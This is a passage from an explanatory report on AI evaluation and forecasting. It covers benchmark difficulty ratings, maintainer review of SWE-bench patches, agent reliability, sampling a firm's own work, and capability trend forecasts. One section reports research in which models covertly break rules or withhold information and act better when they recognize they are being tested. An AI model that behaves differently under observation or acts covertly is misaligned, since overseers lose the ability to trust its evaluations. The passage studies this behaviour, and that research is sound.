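For knowledge of natural science, the first step left 3,785 questions. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of them correctly, and its ability was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level wouldn't change. Unlike a value on the ECI, the ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

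Comparing the two profiles gives a simple prediction. A model with an ability of 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail a task that needs level 4, however strong it is elsewhere. For finer predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each of 15 models, using the 19 ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering a question correctly. They compared this approach with two others, one using a numerical summary of the question's text and the other training a small Llama model on the questions.

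The table below shows AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. The values are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | From the 19 ratings | From a summary of the text | From a trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
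| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On unfamiliar benchmarks, the ratings put the right question first in about three out of four pairs, but the predicted success rates were off by only about 4 percentage points on average. The method is therefore more useful for estimating how many tasks in a batch a model will complete than for deciding whether to trust it with a particular task.

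The predictions were weaker for the six reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their AUROC on unfamiliar benchmarks was between 0.68 and 0.73, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the drop to a shortage of varied and very hard questions. The gap matters because today's leading models are reasoning models. The questions were all text, and few required social or spatial reasoning. The results also don't show how well the method predicts performance on long jobs with many steps. These figures come from the 2025 preprint. Nature published a later version, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, in April 2026.

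A company can use the ratings even without a predictor. If it rates a sample of its own tasks and finds that many need a high level of something the benchmark hardly tests, a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a model can do those tasks.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

In a real project, a bug fix that passes the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified would still need approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing who or what had written them. All but 31 had passed the tests.

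Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get 50%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between benchmark scores and acceptance rates from 35 percentage points to 24. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the changes that passed the tests.

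The adjustment depends on how fair the comparison with the human changes was. Some reviewers may have recognized those changes because the projects had already adopted them, which would have raised the 68% and made the models look worse. But the review was lenient in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers not to reject a change for lacking its own tests.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. METR doesn't conclude that the models are incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would usually revise a change after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. But the result does show that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of a project's bug reports unaided.

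It's unclear whether the gap is growing. Benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap's size for current models is also unknown. Hong tried newer models on Epoch's own work, and none did it to the standard of an employee, which suggests that a gap remains.

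### Success that doesn't repeat

Suppose two models both succeed on 80% of attempts. Model A always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20. Model B has an 80% chance of completing each task. A company can learn which tasks not to give Model A, but it can't do that with Model B. Researchers at Princeton University make this distinction in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) and warn that an average score hides it.

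Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the difference with a consistency score. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs in which a model completes task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, the score is

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2.$$

Over many runs, A would score 1 and B would score 0.36. With only five runs per task, luck makes a model look more consistent than it is. B would average about 0.49, and a model that succeeded half the time at random would average 0.2 instead of 0. Consistency scores are therefore comparable only between models with the same number of runs per task.

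The Princeton comment summarizes results for 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025. The version that Rabanser and colleagues published at a conference in 2026 covers 15, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants that browse the web and handle files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. They left out the other 24 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, simulated technical faults and asked the models how confident they were.

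Accuracy rose much more than reliability over the two years. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled technical faults well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA it had become no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. That distinction matters to a company that wants a model to pass difficult cases to a person.

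Reliability has improved little, but how little depends partly on how it is defined. In the overall reliability score, a model loses points if it takes its steps in a different order each time or if its costs vary, even if it always completes the task. Some users won't care about either. But the models were also inconsistent in whether they completed the task, which nearly everyone cares about. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each.

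An average can also barely change while individual results change a lot. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark items. In a typical comparison, the average score moved by less than one point, but scores on individual items moved by nearly seven points on average, because gains on some items offset losses on others. If a firm's files are full of irrelevant material, the model might therefore fail on tasks it completed in a clean test.

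A company needs a more consistent model when no one checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues say that a model that completes 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be good enough to assist a person but not to act alone. If all ten steps of an unattended process must succeed, and each has an independent 90% chance, the process succeeds about 35% of the time.

### When a model recognizes a test

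A test result can also fail to carry over because the model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an AUROC of 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

Recognizing a test distorts a result only if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) tested models for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and found evidence that awareness of being tested makes models take fewer of them. The training it studied cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%, but the paper couldn't rule out that part of the drop came from o3 recognizing the tests. Both studies used 2025 models, and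 this one measured conduct rather than skill.

An invented example shows how large the error could be. A model breaks a rule in 1% of cases when it thinks it is in a test and in 10% when it doesn't. It recognizes 80% of tests, and it mistakes 5% of real work for a test. Its rate in testing is

$$0.8\times1\%+0.2\times10\%=2.8\%,$$

while its rate at work is

$$0.05\times1\%+0.95\times10\%\approx9.6\%.$$

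Obvious tests can predict behavior poorly even when there is no evidence that models recognize them as tests. Reynolds describes a 2026 study in which Jung and colleagues gave language models questionnaires designed to measure attitudes in people. The models' rankings on the questionnaires didn't match their rankings in realistic tasks, and for sexism and racism the rankings tended to be reversed.

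### Sampling the work itself

A firm deciding whether to use one product can often skip the benchmark and test the product on the firm's own work. Reynolds calls this replacement because the local results replace the benchmark evidence rather than confirm it. Testing the product on 400 requests can't show whether benchmark scores predict defects, because a product built on one model has only one benchmark score. Showing that would require testing several different systems on the same requests. The firm doesn't need to do this if it only wants to know whether this product works.

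Extending a benchmark result to real work stops being worthwhile when connecting the two would take more evidence than testing the work directly. This is often true when a firm has plenty of past requests, can tell good results from bad ones, and is considering only one or two AI products. Benchmarks are still useful for narrowing down a long list of models. They may also be the only option when the real task is too dangerous or too rare to sample, as with an attack on a power grid.

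Reynolds describes a demanding version of this test for the law firm. It uses 200 past requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employee should get, each from a different client. Two lawyers independently list the controlling cases for every request before anyone sees a draft. The product writes each memo twice, once normally and once with irrelevant cases added near the top of its search results. Lawyers review the drafts, and other people score them before and after review without knowing which version they have.

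The firm will accept a serious defect in up to 3% of final memos. It approves a use only if the results rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence and no final memo contains a citation that doesn't exist. In Reynolds's constructed results for normal searches, review reduces the number of defective termination memos from 38 to 1, so that use passes. It reduces the number of defective notice-period memos only from 52 to 18, so that use fails. The same review procedure removes 97% of the defects in termination memos and 65% in notice-period memos, so a catch rate may not carry over from one kind of memo to another, even within one firm.

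When irrelevant cases are added, two termination memos are still defective after review. The upper limit on the defect rate is then 3.11%, so the result is inconclusive. The number of requests needed to get the upper limit below 3% grows quickly with the number of defects:

| Defective final memos | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 1 | 157 |
| 2 | 208 |

The firm should choose the number of requests in advance. If it kept adding requests until the limit fell below 3%, it would be too likely to approve a bad product.

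Most of the cost is skilled labor. The full design involves 800 lists of cases, 800 reviews and 1,600 scorings. If each list took 30 minutes, each review 20 and each scoring 10 (invented figures), the work would take about 930 hours. Testing only termination clauses with normal searches would take about 330 hours, but would support conclusions only about that use.

A change to the model, the database, the instructions or the review procedure can make the results outdated. The firm can reuse its requests, lists and scoring rules, provided it hasn't tuned the product on them, but it needs new drafts and reviews. It can also run the updated product alongside its lawyers for a while, without using the product's memos, and compare the defects. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the firm may have to limit the product to uses where a mistake would do little harm.

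## Forecasting from partial and conflicting results

A forecast starts from the same incomplete scores as any other conclusion about a model, and adds an assumption about how they will change. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Name an event that someone can check, with a date.
2. Choose the series of past results that best predicts events of that kind.
3. Extend the series to the date and translate the result into the event.
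4. Widen the range to allow for measurement error and for a change of trend.
5. Compare the forecast with series that disagree.

### Naming the event and choosing a series

A forecast of a benchmark score has to specify the benchmark version, the harness and the evaluator. Without those details, two people could settle the forecast "Some model will score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" differently, because Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

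A forecast's error also depends on the exact date it is checked, because the highest score rises in steps. In Epoch AI's table, the highest ECI was 150.0 when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and 150.3 on 17 November. Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1 the next day. Extending the trend of 14 points a year from GPT-5 would have given about 154 on both days, which was nearly four points too high on 17 November and one point too high on 18 November.

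Ho and colleagues found that the series whose subject is closest to the event can be a poor predictor of it. They tried to predict METR's time horizons from other results, using about 60% of the models to fit the relationship and the rest to test it. Their combined capability estimate had an $R^2$ of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough models in common. SWE-bench Verified, which tests software work much as METR's tasks do, had a negative $R^2$, meaning that its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, it is easy to get a fit that close by luck.

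### Turning a gain in capability into a score

Epoch AI's published parameters for WeirdML and ARC-AGI are convenient for a worked example because the two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, and different slopes. Suppose the best model has an ECI of 140 and gains 15 points in a year. Its expected scores are then

$$\sigma\big(0.08\,(155-145.4)\big)\approx 68\% \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma\big(0.21\,(155-145.4)\big)\approx 88\%.$$

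| Gain in the year | ECI after a year | Score with slope 0.08 | Score with slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 7.5 points | 147.5 | 54% | 61% |
| 15 points | 155 | 68% | 88% |
| 30 points | 170 | 88% | 99% |

The same 15-point gain in capability adds 29 percentage points to the score on the first benchmark and 63 to the score on the second. Another 15-point gain would add 20 and 11, respectively. Someone who watched only the second benchmark would see a leap followed by a slowdown, although capability rose steadily.

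Now suppose the event is a score of at least 80%, which requires an ECI of 162.7 on the first benchmark and 152.0 on the second. The probability of each depends on the uncertainty in today's ECI and in the year's gain. With invented standard deviations of 2 points for today's ECI and 4 for the gain, the combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{2^2+4^2}\approx 4.5$. On a bell curve centered on 155, the model has a 4% chance of reaching 162.7 and a 75% chance of reaching 152.0.

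Scores also vary around their expected values. If the standard deviation is 8 percentage points near a score of 80%, that corresponds to about 6.3 ECI points on the first benchmark and 2.4 on the second. Including this variation changes the chances to about 16% and 72%. Noise matters more on the first benchmark because its slope is shallower, so the same change in score corresponds to a larger difference in capability.

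A gain of 30 points in a year still has almost no probability under the bell curve, so the forecaster has to account for a change of trend separately. If they assign a 10% chance to a gain twice the usual size and a 10% chance to one half the usual size, the probability of reaching 80% on the first benchmark rises from 16% to 21%. It rises because reaching 80% was already unlikely, so a slower pace could lower the probability only slightly.

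### A forecast from November 2025, one year later

Ho and colleagues estimated that the capability of the best models was rising by 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 on that scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The same models score 130 and 150 on the ECI, so one unit is about 24 ECI points, and the estimated rate is about 13 ECI points a year, with a range of 11 to 16.

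Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, that rate gives about 164 for September 2026, when Astra was released with a score of 166. For 11 November it gives 167, or 164 to 170 using the ends of the interval, but Claude Fable 5.2 had 174 by then. Some of the excess may come from Epoch's revisions, since Astra's score had risen by three points between editions. The interval also covers only the average slope, so a single model can land well above or below the line. Even so, the forecast was probably a little low.

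The same thing had happened in a test on older data. Ho and colleagues extended the trend from the start of September 2024, and it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They had deliberately chosen a difficult cutoff, just before the first reasoning models came out.

Their forecast of time horizons is harder to use. The formula, with the horizon in minutes and capability $C$ in the paper's units, is

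$$\text{horizon}=e^{3.69\,C-4.58}.$$

A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so the horizon doubles every 4.1 months. A footnote in the paper gives about 4 months, but the main text gives about 5, which would fit a gain of 0.45. Over three years, the horizon grows about 440-fold if it doubles every 4.1 months and about 150-fold if it doubles every 5. The paper also forecasts a capability of around 4.4 units for October 2028 and converts this to 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30. But putting 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. Anyone relying on these figures should recalculate them first.

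The formula has been right to within a factor of about two for models released since. Claude Opus 4.6's ECI of 155.0 implies a horizon of 6.5 hours, while METR estimated 12. GPT-5.6 Sol's 161.1 implies about 17 hours. METR (2026) got 11.3 hours for Sol by its usual rule, with an interval so wide (5 to 40 hours) that it hardly tests the formula. Fable 5.2's 174 implies about 125 hours, and METR has no published set of tasks that could test that.

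### When a measure runs out

Once a model succeeds at most of METR's longest tasks, it fails too few of them to show where its success rate crosses 50%. In January, METR (2026) went from 14 to 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours. The next month, METR (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated in a progress report. On 8 May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

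An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, shows how sensitive the top of this scale is to small errors. Across METR's results, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points in the raw share of tasks solved. An error of 3 points, which chance or a few faulty tasks could produce, would change a horizon by about 40%. Better results can also shorten the estimated horizon. If Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks are all changed to successes, its horizon falls by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% earlier.

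The series also has gaps. METR says that its page isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and in May the page had no values for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 included five tasks chosen to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). These tasks can inform a judgment about that model, but they don't extend a trend line. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote METR's most recent assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

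FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated even faster. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025, and 14 months later Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI reports Astra's score as 98%. The 5% and 97.6% scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first was on the original 50 problems and the second on the corrected set of 43, but the corrections can't account for most of the increase.

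A forecaster in July 2025 would have had little chance of predicting Astra's score. The highest ECI rose from about 148 to 166 over those months. Someone who knew that in advance and started from a score of 5% would have forecast 19% for Astra with WeirdML's slope and 72% with ARC-AGI's. Nobody could have worked out the right slope from scores that were nearly all close to zero. Astra was also stronger in mathematics than its general ECI suggests. Its score is so near the maximum that a much better model could solve only one more problem.

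### Whether progress sped up in 2024

How much to widen a forecast depends partly on how often trends have changed. Epoch AI found that the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, and that growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024. Epoch notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. It seems more credible because two separate measures show it.

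The essay on the missing y-axis disputes that. Many of the ECI's benchmarks date from 2024 or later and concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. METR's tasks also come from several collections, starting with very short software actions and continuing with longer tasks. Models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones at about the time their progress seemed to speed up. If the later tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look like acceleration in both series, and their agreement would reflect a shared error. WeirdML, a single benchmark throughout, showed no acceleration. The essay calls its explanation far from conclusive, and reasoning models may well account for much of the change.

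A forecaster doesn't always have to settle this dispute. The faster rate is the better guide to scores on future benchmarks built in the same way, whatever caused it. But the dispute is a reason to allow for a slower rate too when predicting what models will be able to do outside benchmarks.

Spotting the next change early is also difficult. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but their method also raised a false alarm in 38% of cases in which nothing had changed. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled, and the method never misses a real doubling, an alarm raises that to

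$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.90\times0.38}\approx 23\%.$$

The eventual slowdown that many people expect is hard to predict from the data. METR found that exponential growth fitted its time horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. It rejects fitting an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and tiny differences in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. Past results therefore can't rule out a ceiling.

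### Comparing the series for 2026

By late 2026 the available measures disagreed about how fast AI was improving, but the ECI can still be compared with its trend. At 14 points a year from GPT-5, the record should have been about 168 in November. It was 174, although part of the difference may come from Epoch's revisions. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* names GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November, and Fable 5.2 as the two models at the top of the index.

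The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, in which AI systems attempt real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. People judge whether the work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The best system met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%. The newer models also had stronger harnesses, so the improvement may not come entirely from the models. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, although GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher ECI.

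The most pessimistic evidence comes from OpenAI and Google data on how their own staff use AI. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these data contradict the extrapolations from METR's chart. The length of research task that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations imply. It also grew more slowly than predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress.

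| Series | Latest result | Comparison with trend |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 174 in November | About six points above a trend of 14 a year |
| METR's time horizons | 11.3 hours for Sol in June | Too uncertain to compare |
| AISI's cyber tasks | May | Above trend, but before the autumn models |
| Remote Labor Index | 15.8% for Fable 5 | Rising, with too few results for a trend |
| OpenAI's internal research tasks | October | Well below extrapolations of METR's chart, over four months |

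Most of the developers' own benchmarks are too new to have a trend, but they can still help compare models, even when some results are missing. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113. To match Astra, Fable would have had to score about 75 points higher on the nine missing tasks than on the rest. That's unlikely, so the missing tasks probably don't explain Astra's lead. A low effort setting doesn't explain it either, because Fable ran at its maximum.

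### Whether forecasters expect too little or too much

Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The forecast by Ho and colleagues and their test on 2024 data also underestimated progress, though by less.

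When a forecaster underestimates several benchmark scores, the misses may share one cause, which would make them weaker evidence of poor forecasting than independent misses. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten benchmarks a 10% chance of passing some high score, and all ten do. If the results were independent, the odds against this would be ten billion to one, and the forecaster would clearly be doing something wrong. If one unexpected advance raised all ten scores together, the odds could be as short as nine to one. People also like to ask about new benchmarks that current models fail, and developers then work on those benchmarks, so scores on them may rise faster than general ability.

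Naam, by contrast, thinks forecasts of real work have been far too high and are getting worse. One reason is that benchmark makers need tasks that software can grade, and these are tidier than most jobs. METR largely agrees. Its tasks are self-contained, and it compares models with people who have no more background than a new hire. It has also found that models do substantially worse when a person judges the whole result than when it is checked automatically. Hong's finding that no model met Epoch's standard for an employee is also consistent with this.

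The companies' internal figures could understate progress, however, because staff choose which tasks to give an AI system and may hand over harder ones as it improves. The success rate could then stay flat while the system got better. Repeating a fixed set of real tasks with each new model would avoid this. Epoch AI proposes tests of roughly this kind, in which people pick tasks from their own jobs and regularly check how well AI does them.

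The two records are compatible, because a model can improve quickly on benchmarks while the work people can safely give it changes slowly. Someone who needs to forecast both should forecast them separately and score each forecast. A common measure is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 21% forecast in the worked example would score 0.04 if the model failed to reach 80% and 0.62 if it succeeded. A single score is little evidence of how good a forecaster is, but over many unrelated events, a forecaster whose forecasts are persistently too low for benchmarks and too high for work could see both errors and correct each separately.
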